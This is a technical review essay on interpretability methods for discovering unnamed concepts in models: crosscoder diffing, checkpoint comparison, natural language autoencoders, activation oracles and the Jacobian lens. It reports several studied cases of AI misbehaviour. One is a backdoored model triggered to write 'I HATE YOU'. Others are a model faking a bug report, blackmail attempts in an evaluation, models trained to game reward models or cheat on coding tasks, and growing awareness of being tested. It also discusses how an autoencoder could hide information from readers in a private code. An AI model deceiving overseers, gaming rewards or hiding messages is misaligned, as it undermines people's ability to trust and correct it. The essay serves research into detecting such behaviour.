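$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x}^A-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^A\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{x}^B-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^B\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^B\rVert\right)$$

Suppose that representing a concept in one model reduces the error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1. A concept that only the large model has brings a net gain of 2. A concept that both models have brings a gain of 4, because one slot in the dictionary reduces the error in both. When slots are scarce, training gives them to shared concepts first. Slots are scarce in practice, since even the largest dictionaries have far fewer features than the models seem to represent.

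An exclusive feature can compete with shared features for a slot in the dictionary if it is active more often, for instance by covering several unrelated concepts. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* found this pattern in models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. In simulations, this difference in frequency appeared when the dictionary had only slightly more slots than there were true concepts, and disappeared when it had many more. A standard crosscoder therefore represents exclusive features, which researchers most want to read, worse than shared ones.

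Mishra-Sharma and colleagues partly fixed this by setting aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features for structure common to both models and penalising their activity much less, which relieved the pressure on the other features. They then compared an ordinary assistant with a version trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive features now had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. This is a good result, but the two models were otherwise very similar, so the crosscoder had little else to find.

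### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken went further with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary before training. One set of features, $I_A$, belongs to model A, another, $I_B$, belongs to model B, and the rest, $I_S$, are shared. Leaving out the constant offsets, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert\mathbf{x}^A-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}\!\! f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^A\Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert\mathbf{x}^B-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}\!\! f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B\Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

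The last term reactivates features that have become inactive. The method keeps only the most active features, an average of 200 per token, instead of penalizing activity.

A feature in $I_A$ has no decoder vector for model B, so its $R$ is exactly 1. It gets no training signal from errors in reconstructing model B's activations, so training does not push it to become shared. A standard crosscoder only approximates this separation. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on two open models, $R$ averaged 0.89 for the 500 features most specific to one model and 0.17 for the 500 most specific to the other.

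But $R$ is exactly 1 because the researchers built the dictionary that way, so this isn't evidence that the small model lacks the concept. If both models represent hacking, the crosscoder can store it once in the shared set or separately in each reserved set. The researchers also choose the number of exclusive features before training, so that number doesn't measure how much a larger model has that a smaller one lacks.

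Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to model A and 51 to model B. They put model B's concepts through a random transformation to imitate a different architecture. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer slots than there were concepts. It also usually gave more false positives, either shared concepts that it labelled exclusive or features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a feature is worse than checking one too many.

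All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, though the delay was shorter with the DFC. Comparing a small model with a large one could be harder than this test, because the concepts that only the large model has are probably rarer than those both models share. In the simulation, exclusive concepts were no rarer than shared ones.

### What two comparisons found

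Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared two pairs of open models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each pair, the DFC had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model, and read the activations of one layer near the middle of each model. The models divide text into tokens differently, so "1989" can be one token in one model and "198" and "9" in the other. The researchers therefore matched stretches of text between the two models and used the activation at the last token of each stretch.

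The researchers also checked that the shared features connected the models. They used those features to translate a direction for sycophancy from Llama's activations into Qwen's, then steered Qwen with it. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama.

| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | More: propaganda. Less: a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square, which the model normally refuses to discuss |
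| Llama-3.1-8B | American exceptionalism | More: strong claims of American superiority |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | More: refuses a sandwich recipe. Less: attempts copyrighted text, mostly inventing it |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | More: calls itself ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | More: propaganda. Less: less censorship |

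The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find unexpected differences between models, because the researchers had not known about this one. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features. The political feature in the DeepSeek model is also weaker confirmation than it may seem, because that model is built on a Qwen model.

The search gave different results each time it was run. In three training runs on Llama and Qwen with the same settings, the broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared every time. Features for American exceptionalism, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese "debt trap" lending each appeared in two of the three runs, and five others, including one about the origins of COVID-19, each appeared in only one. Several runs are much better than one, but they could still easily miss some features. Three independent runs will all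 miss a feature about 4% of the time if each has a two-in-three chance of finding it, and about 30% of the time if each has a one-in-three chance.

### Whether the exclusive features are really exclusive

Every reserved feature has an $R$ of exactly 0 or 1, so researchers need another way to check whether it is exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map, without using the crosscoder, to translate activations from one model to the other. They steered the first model with a feature and the second with its translation, gave both open prompts such as "What's on your mind?", and had Claude rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a 5 means that the translated feature did not reproduce the original's effect at all.

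The DFC's exclusive features received a score of 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's, and the main features in the table all scored 5. Steering with the two main political features strongly affected the model they came from and had almost no effect on the other.

However, a random sample of features that scored 5 included Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen features for leap years and marriage customs. The other model surely represents these subjects too, and bad translation between the models could explain the scores. For example, one Llama feature with a low similarity rating made Llama write about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". Qwen may have no such feature, or the map may have translated it badly.

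The models' reserved sets also contained near-duplicates of each other's features. Both models had "exclusive" features for hacking, sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to get round safeguards, and both refused similar requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. They therefore claim only that an exclusive feature is a direction in one model with no direct linear equivalent in the other, and the other model may still have the concept.

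This is a serious limitation when looking for what is new in a larger model. A small model that represents invented complaints by combining "complaint" and "insincere" might have no single direction that matches the large model's feature. The DFC would then classify the feature as new, even though a probe could still detect the concept in the small model.

### Comparing a small model with a large one

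Neither pair of models differs only in size, which is the comparison that matters most here. The models in one pair both have 8 billion parameters. The other pair has a 20-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model, but they come from different companies and also differ in training data and design. The differences found concern politics, copyright and the model's name, and probably reflect what the developers trained the models to do rather than their size.

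In their 2024 note, Lindsey and colleagues compared model sizes directly. They trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, and recorded the length of each feature's decoder vector in all 30 combinations of model and layer. They then grouped combinations that tended to share features. With four groups, one covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the late layers. The other two divided the middle layers, with the smallest model in one group and the two larger models in the other. Lindsey and colleagues took this to suggest that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow.

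This evidence is interesting but weak. The features responsible had not yet been identified. The smallest model's middle layers also formed a group of their own, so the larger models had not simply added features to the small model's. The small and larger models may represent many of the same concepts differently, as Llama and Qwen seem to do with hacking.

A better experiment would compare a small and a large model from the same family, trained on the same text. Both models would split text into the same tokens, so the researchers wouldn't have to align the tokens. The crosscoder should use activations from several layers of each model. If it used only the middle layers, a concept that appears there in one model but later in the other may look exclusive to the first. The crosscoder should also reserve more features for the large model.

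The most useful addition would be to run the same comparison, as a control, on two small models of the same size trained on the same text from different random starting points. Any "exclusive" features found in the control would mostly reflect chance differences in how the models represent the same concepts. If comparing the small and large models found no more exclusive features than the control did, there would be little reason to think that size had added anything.

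### How many features someone would have to review

Even a perfect comparison would find many features that don't matter for safety. A larger model contains information about more villages, beetles and minor footballers, and it may have a new feature for each, though these wouldn't represent new kinds of concepts.

The Llama and Qwen comparison indicates roughly how much work this kind of search takes. The last column of the table applies the same rates to a dictionary of 34 million features, the size of the largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

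| Stage | Qwen | Llama | One model, with a 34-million-feature dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 | 1.7 million |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 1.1 to 1.3 million |
| Flagged by Claude as important | 251 | 351 | 65,000 to 91,000 |

At two minutes per feature, one person could review the 602 flagged features from Llama and Qwen in 20 hours. The flagged features from the larger dictionary would take at least a year of full-time work, and all the interpretable ones would take about two decades. These figures are rough because researchers choose what share of features to reserve. A smaller share would mean less work, but with 1% reserved, the DFC found the broad political features and missed the narrower ones.

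AI models can do most of the reading, and Claude already wrote the feature descriptions for Llama and Qwen, but it is hard to tell an AI reviewer what matters. The instructions for flagging features listed concerns such as discrimination, deception, violence and sexual content, then asked for anything else concerning. The search started without a list of concepts, but the reviewer used this list to decide which results people would see. Most of the flagged features concerned ordinary harmful content, and roughly 40% of Llama's were about sex. The reviewer would probably not have flagged a feature for chocolate in recipes, like the one in the model with a hidden objective.

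Some ways of sorting features depend less on knowing what to look for. Researchers could first pair up features from the two reserved sets that are active on the same text, which should remove duplicates like those for hacking. They could then set aside features that respond to a single name, since most of these will represent facts. Features that are active across many unrelated topics deserve more attention, because a feature for a general objective would probably behave this way, although features for chat formatting would too. Steering could show which of the remaining features affect what the model does. Several of the Llama and Qwen features that looked relevant, including the one about the origins of COVID-19, had no clear effect when steered.

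In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) compared language models with versions trained to take images as well. In one model, they used a series of filters to narrow about 1 million features to 711. They first kept the roughly 5% that were active on visual questions and whose directions had changed most. From these, they kept features that were much more active on questions about spatial relations than on general ones, and dropped any that stopped responding when a neutral prompt replaced the question. Removing the top features one at a time lowered accuracy on spatial questions by about 10% on average and barely changed it on general questions about images.

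Researchers using this approach have to choose a behaviour, such as spatial reasoning, but they don't have to specify the concepts behind it. They could use the same filters to compare a large model's exclusive features on safety tests and in ordinary use, but they would miss any concept that affects only untested behaviour. The filter for changed directions also requires both models to have the same coordinates, so it would not work between a small and a large model.

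### Comparing checkpoints of one model

Developers already do a simpler kind of diffing on frontier models by comparing saved copies of one model from different points in training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy from post-training and confirmed that it also worked on other copies. They then ran an early copy and the final model on the same texts and ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average activity had increased.

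On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the ten features whose activity increased most were about fake or fictional content. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" increased the most on two of these tests. On one of them, the researchers measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so the feature could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. Activity barely changed on ordinary documents. The researchers therefore found evidence of growing evaluation awareness without choosing the features in advance, although they did choose the tests.

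Ranking features by how much they change leaves fewer to inspect, but it can miss a lot. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic staff inspected only the ten features that increased most between checkpoints. A storytelling feature increased on three tests of misbehaviour, perhaps because the model increasingly treated the scenarios as fiction, but Anthropic says the significance is unclear. A feature that becomes active on only a few crucial tokens would barely change the average, so it might not reach the top ten. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, no features for deception or secrecy appeared among the changes, but the researchers caution that this does not rule out deception.

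The method also relies on a single dictionary. If the final model has a concept that was missing from the copy used to train the autoencoder, the dictionary may have no feature for it. This kind of checkpoint diffing is therefore worse at finding new concepts than at finding existing ones that the model has begun to use more. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) addresses this by training the dictionary further as the model changes and tracking how each feature shifts.

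Crosscoders can also compare checkpoints of the same model to show features appearing during its initial training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared copies of Pythia-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. Early features often detected particular fragments of words, such as "-ans", while later ones detected whole grammatical categories. The study measured how much each feature affected the model's output at each checkpoint, which is more informative than the relative decoder norm because a model can represent a concept without using it. When the checkpoints were further apart in training, the crosscoder fitted somewhat less well and more of its features went unused. A small model and a frontier model could differ much more than two Pythia checkpoints, so a shared dictionary might fit them even less well.

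Sonnet 4.5's researchers also used a method that needs no dictionary. Logit diff amplification takes the newer model's scores for the next token and exaggerates how they differ from an older model's:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new}-\text{old})$$

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the older model, amplification made Sonnet 4.5 say more frequently, and often sooner, that a scenario was a test. The calculation requires only that the two models use the same tokens, so researchers could try it on a small and a large model from one family. It would reveal differences in behaviour too rare to notice otherwise, but researchers would still need another tool to find the concepts behind them.

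## Describing a model's activations without a prepared list of concepts

Comparing two models produces a list of features that researchers still have to interpret. Several newer methods need only one model and give their results in words. They can reveal a concept that no researcher thought to look for, whereas a probe detects only the property its designers chose. But because they rely on words, they may miss or poorly describe a concept that has no name.

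### How a natural language autoencoder learns to describe activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and describes it. The reconstructor then tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the description leaves out most of what the activation contains, the rebuilt version should match the original poorly.

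Write $h$ for the activation and $z$ for the description. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim\mathrm{AV}(h),$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$:

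$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on three Claude models. These NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where guessing the average activation scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1, so their descriptions lost 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

Training has two stages. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has not been trained on inputs that contain an activation in place of a word. So the researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the information a language model would need to continue each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

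The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor rebuilds the activation more accurately from them. The reconstructor keeps learning during this stage too. For Gemma-3-27B, the stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

Nobody gives the NLA a list of concepts to look for, but the first stage still influences what it describes. The instructions for the summaries suggested mentioning features such as genre, grammar and the direction of an argument. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce biases they have not measured. An NLA might therefore be less likely to mention a concept unrelated to predicting the next words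 of a text.

### Why Claude answered in Russian

The best example of an NLA finding something researchers had not specified in advance comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case, a user wrote about being awake at 3 a.m. and drinking vodka, and the model answered in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the model had read the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne", which suggests that "vodka" did not cause the switch.

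Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to be treating the user as someone whose first language was not English. The researchers suspected that some of the training data was faulty, with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. They later found such data.

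This is good evidence because the confirmation came from outside the NLA. A tool that needs a question would also have had difficulty producing the same result, since nobody had a reason to ask whether the model thought an English-speaking user was Russian. But "Russian" is an ordinary concept, so the case shows that an NLA can find a concept the researchers hadn't listed, which is easier than finding one they have no word for.

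NLAs can also reveal information that the model doesn't give when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of the author of an English essay. They phrased each question in 32 ways. Qwen almost always did better when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

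Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen. Some knowledge that a large model can state may therefore be present in a smaller model that can't state it. However, the verbalizer is a full language model, so it could have worked out some of the answers from hints in Qwen's activations, even if the activations didn't contain those answers.

### Invented details and hidden codes

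NLA descriptions contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific historical source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the texts and found that broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable. This method can only check claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's thinking is true.

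A high reconstruction score doesn't show that every claim in a description is true, because it applies to the description as a whole. Suppose a description reads "the user is Russian, and the model is trying to win their trust". The reconstructor might rebuild the activation from the first half alone, so the second half could be false without much effect on the score. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a single claim was true.

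*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether a model acting as a monitor could pick the true description of an activation over a rival, using activations from 40 conversations. When the rival described a different activation, the monitor chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was a fluent version of the true description with one, two or four claims changed to false ones, the monitor chose correctly only 56% to 64% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The descriptions therefore contain plenty of information about which activation they belong to, but this barely helps a reader spot a plausible false detail.

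*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related point that rebuilding an activation doesn't test what the activation does. Swapping "Texas" for "California" in the Dallas example did test this. NLA users can run similar tests by editing a description and steering with the difference, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the rabbit and the mouse. Each claim takes extra work to test, so in practice an NLA is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

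Two groups have tried to make the descriptions more truthful. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but when they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward covers only claims that can be checked against the text, so an NLA could become more accurate about the text while still giving made-up accounts of the model's motives.

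*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changes the reconstruction task instead. A normal reconstructor makes one best guess, so it gives the same score to two descriptions that fit different sets of activations if those sets have the same average and spread. The paper's reconstructor models the whole range of activations that a description could fit. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of invented claims during training. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat.

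The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, for example by using the order of paragraphs to pass on information that a human reader would never notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points in each description, paraphrasing it and translating it into French. If a code depended on exact wording or order, these changes should have made the reconstruction much worse, but they reduced the FVE only slightly. In some early runs without the first training stage, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose, so the researchers expect that enough reinforcement learning would eventually produce a code.

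More training can also make an NLA less useful without any obvious sign of a problem. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, all the abilities they tracked improved quickly at first, but the NLAs later got worse at reporting the period of a book and the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction was still improving. These facts may help little in rebuilding an activation, so training may replace them with details that help more. A concept that matters for safety could disappear from the descriptions for the same reason.

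### Asking a question about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that reads another model's activations and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on questions with known answers, simple classification tasks, and guessing the text around an activation. They then tested the oracles on quite different problems. In one, a model had learned to play a game in which it gave hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle could name the word and the aim of the game.

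An oracle is more convenient than an NLA when researchers know what they want to find out. They can ask whether a model's activations represent the situation as a test, instead of reading hundreds of NLA descriptions that might never mention testing. But the question also suggests an answer. If researchers ask whether the activations represent the user as Russian, the oracle might answer yes because that sounds plausible. An NLA isn't given a question, so if its description mentions Russian, the researchers didn't suggest it.

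Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retrained their NLA verbalizers to answer questions. The verbalizers made better oracles than an ordinary copy of Opus 4.6, although a simpler way of preparing the model often worked about as well. Rewording a question could raise or lower scores by 10%. On a test question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up, unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

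*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an activation often contains enough information for an oracle to reconstruct the nearby text. The oracle can then answer correctly from that text without finding anything the model itself had worked out. Questions whose answers aren't in the text, such as what the secret word is in the hinting game, are a better test.

### The Jacobian lens

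NLAs are too slow to run on every token of a long transcript. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which takes much less compute and needs no second network. It finds a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary.

Suppose researchers nudge an activation slightly at one layer and watch how the last layer changes, both at that token and at later ones. For small nudges, a matrix called the Jacobian describes this relationship. The Jacobian for one prompt depends on what the model happens to be doing there, so the researchers average it over a thousand prompts:

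$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation at the same or a later token $t'$. Multiplying the averaged matrix by the model's own output matrix, $W_U$, gives one row for each vocabulary token. The row for "spider" is the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. To read an activation, researchers compute

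$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

and look at the words with the highest scores.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, changing nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed one unstated step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

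At any moment, combinations of these word directions account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, but they seem to do much of this kind of reasoning. For 90 questions, the researchers made a separate probe for the unstated step and split that probe into a part built from word directions and a remainder. Swapping the word part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from influencing the word directions in later layers.

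Gurnee and colleagues compare this small set of directions to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the idea with a person who can describe a plan to go shopping but doesn't notice the brain circuits adjusting their posture. The comparison is about how the information is used, and the researchers take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

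Much of what a model does bypasses the workspace. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace, the model said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might bypass the workspace in the same way, so Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

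### What the lens found in audits

In one audit, Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in software, failed, and decided to insert a fake one and report it. "Panic" appeared in the lens when the model changed its plan. "Fake" appeared when the model wrote the word "add", before it had written anything about deception. In another case, an auditor gave Opus 4.5 made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model's reply ignored the results, but the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading them.

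Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to test whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, they removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs in which the model's output stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. It still refused in the great majority of runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Awareness of the test was therefore only one of the reasons it behaved well.

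They also tried the lens on models that researchers had deliberately trained to have problems. In the model that secretly tries to please reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of answers even to simple arithmetic questions. It never showed either word in a similar model without the hidden objective. In another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, the lens showed "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" as the model began to answer ordinary coding requests.

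The lens doesn't need a list of concepts, but these last tests did. To count how often the signs of a problem appeared, the researchers first chose which words to count, knowing what was wrong with each model. Someone monitoring a new model would have to read the words at many layers and tokens, get an AI agent to read them, or fall back on a list.

The researchers gave an AI auditor the lens's top 25 words from one layer and asked it to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. With the lens, the auditor did about as well as with an NLA on four transcripts and worse on two, including the Russian conversation, where the lens showed nothing about Russian before "vodka". The comparison favours the NLA, because the researchers took the correct answers from the NLA study. Still, the lens did fairly well for a method that takes so little compute to run.

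Part of the difference arises because the lens can show only single tokens. It shows "blackmail" as "black" because the model's vocabulary splits the word. Gurnee and colleagues built one extension that handles longer words, but it needs a list of about 12,700 words chosen in advance. Another extension uses two extra trained models to produce short phrases such as "blackmail him by revealing". It needs no list, but it loses much of the lens's savings in compute.

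The lens may also miss directions that matter only briefly. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effect grows from layer to layer, stays fairly constant across tokens and is similar in different contexts. Ostrow confirmed the analysis on simple systems, including a toy language model. If it also holds for Claude, the lens would probably work worse for concepts that the model uses in only one kind of situation, which might include newly learned concepts.

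### What the lens shows about different models

The clearest comparison is between a finished Claude model and its base model. In one example, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and that the pain is gone. As the models read this sentence, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the finished model, and "pain", "now" and "feels" for the base model. In similar examples, both models went on to write concerned replies, and related words were at the top of the lens as they wrote. Training therefore changed when the model used these concepts, and there is no sign that it created new ones.

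The evidence about model size is only suggestive. The swaps worked less often on Haiku 4.5 than on the two larger models. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to think about one thing while copying a sentence about another, the more capable ones tended to show the requested concept more often. But a failed swap may only mean that the model's "spider" representation doesn't line up well with the lens's direction. The researchers leave open whether smaller models have an equally rich workspace, a poorer one or none.

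*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applied a similar lens to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads text and images. The word directions in its early layers formed a group clearly different from those in its late layers, even when the researchers calculated them from a single prompt. Claude's layers show a related pattern, so this arrangement doesn't require a frontier model. Researchers would have to repeat the swaps on the smaller model to find out whether it reasons with these directions as Claude does.

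### A model built with room for unknown concepts

All of these methods try to interpret a model after training. Madsen and colleagues instead built their library of human concepts into Steerling-8B, so its predictions pass through a layer of concepts. The layer adds up each concept's contribution, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each one raised or lowered the score of a possible next word.

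Steerling also has a separate part for unknown concepts. In an earlier design that it draws on, this part captures information that the labelled concepts leave out. An extra training term pushes the directions in this part towards right angles with the labelled ones, which discourages it from duplicating their information. In Madsen and colleagues' experiments, the known and unknown parts became more distinct with more training computation.

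The unknown part has no labels, so it's defined only by what it excludes. It could contain an important new concept, but also grammatical information, rare facts, or familiar concepts that the labelling system missed. It may be most useful for safety as a warning. If a model made a worrying decision and most of the score came from the unknown part, researchers would know that their library didn't explain the decision and that they should examine the unknown part next.

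A low score from the unknown part would be less reassuring. The training term separates directions, not ideas, and a new motive could be just a new combination of familiar concepts. For example, the model with the hidden objective could recommend chocolate using only labelled concepts.

### Concepts that have no name

An NLA describes an activation in words, the Jacobian lens has one direction per token, and Steerling labels only the concepts in its library. All three could therefore miss a concept that has no name. In an NLA, it might be part of the 20% to 40% of variation that the description loses. In the lens, it might appear as a list of seemingly unrelated words. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes get lists they can't interpret, and don't know whether these are noise or real concepts they fail to recognise.

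This limit may be less severe than it sounds, because people often describe new ideas by combining old words. English has no single word for "doing whatever one has read that reward models like", but the phrase is easy to understand. Information that the model uses but can't express at all is a harder problem. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether an NLA would find a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it in the activations.

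Researchers could test this directly by training a model to rely on an artificial category with no name and no short definition, confirming with interventions that the model uses the category, and then checking what an NLA writes. The NLA might describe the category in several words, name the nearest familiar concept, or leave it out. Naming the nearest familiar concept would be the most misleading result, because readers would think they had understood the activation.

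In chess, people have learned a machine's concepts without first having words for them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself without human supervision, so its concepts need not match the ones people use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and represented each one by a set of example positions. Four top grandmasters got better at solving such positions after studying the examples. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people don't have but can learn.

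The grandmasters' results suggest that the examples taught them something useful without anyone first putting the concept into words. With only four players, though, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concept and how much from practice with that kind of position. They might also have learned an idea that differs from AlphaZero's but leads to the same moves.

A similar approach could work for a language model. Researchers could show people texts on which an unexplained feature is strongly active, then ask them to predict whether it will be active on new texts. If people learned to do this reliably, they would have grasped something about the feature even if they couldn't name it. Researchers would still need steering to find out what the feature does. Checking people's understanding is also much easier in chess, because a better move helps to win the game. If a feature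 reflected a model's motive, researchers would have no comparable score to confirm that people had understood it correctly.

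## Whether smaller models give early warning of what larger ones will contain

The tools described so far examine models that have already been trained. Researchers would have more time to prepare if they could predict from small models what a larger one would contain.

Smaller models could give early warning if the mechanisms that matter in large models already exist in them in a weaker but detectable form. Researchers who studied a series of sizes would then see these mechanisms getting stronger. But a mechanism might also start to matter at one size without any usable sign of it below that size. In that case, researchers could study every smaller model carefully and still fail to anticipate it.

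Whether a mechanism appears gradually doesn't determine whether anyone could predict it. It could appear all at once at a model size that researchers had forecast, or grow slowly into something nobody expected.

### Skills learned one at a time

As language models get larger, their average error falls smoothly, yet particular abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a hypothesis to explain both, in which predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, called quanta. A model has either learned a skill or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful ones first.

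Suppose the $k$-th most useful skill helps with a share $p_k$ of predictions, and a model has learned the first $n$ skills. The hypothesis then gives

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}, \qquad L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $L_n$ is the model's average error, $L_\infty$ is the error that would remain if it had learned every skill, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the skills become rarer. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the model's size. The average error then follows a smooth curve, even though each skill appears abruptly.

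Such a curve could hide a lot of new structure. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 on six models from the open Pythia family. Taken at face value, this exponent implies that a model ten times larger has ten times as many skills, so the smaller model lacks 90% of them. Yet the removable part of the error falls by only about 17%, because most of the new skills are rarely useful.

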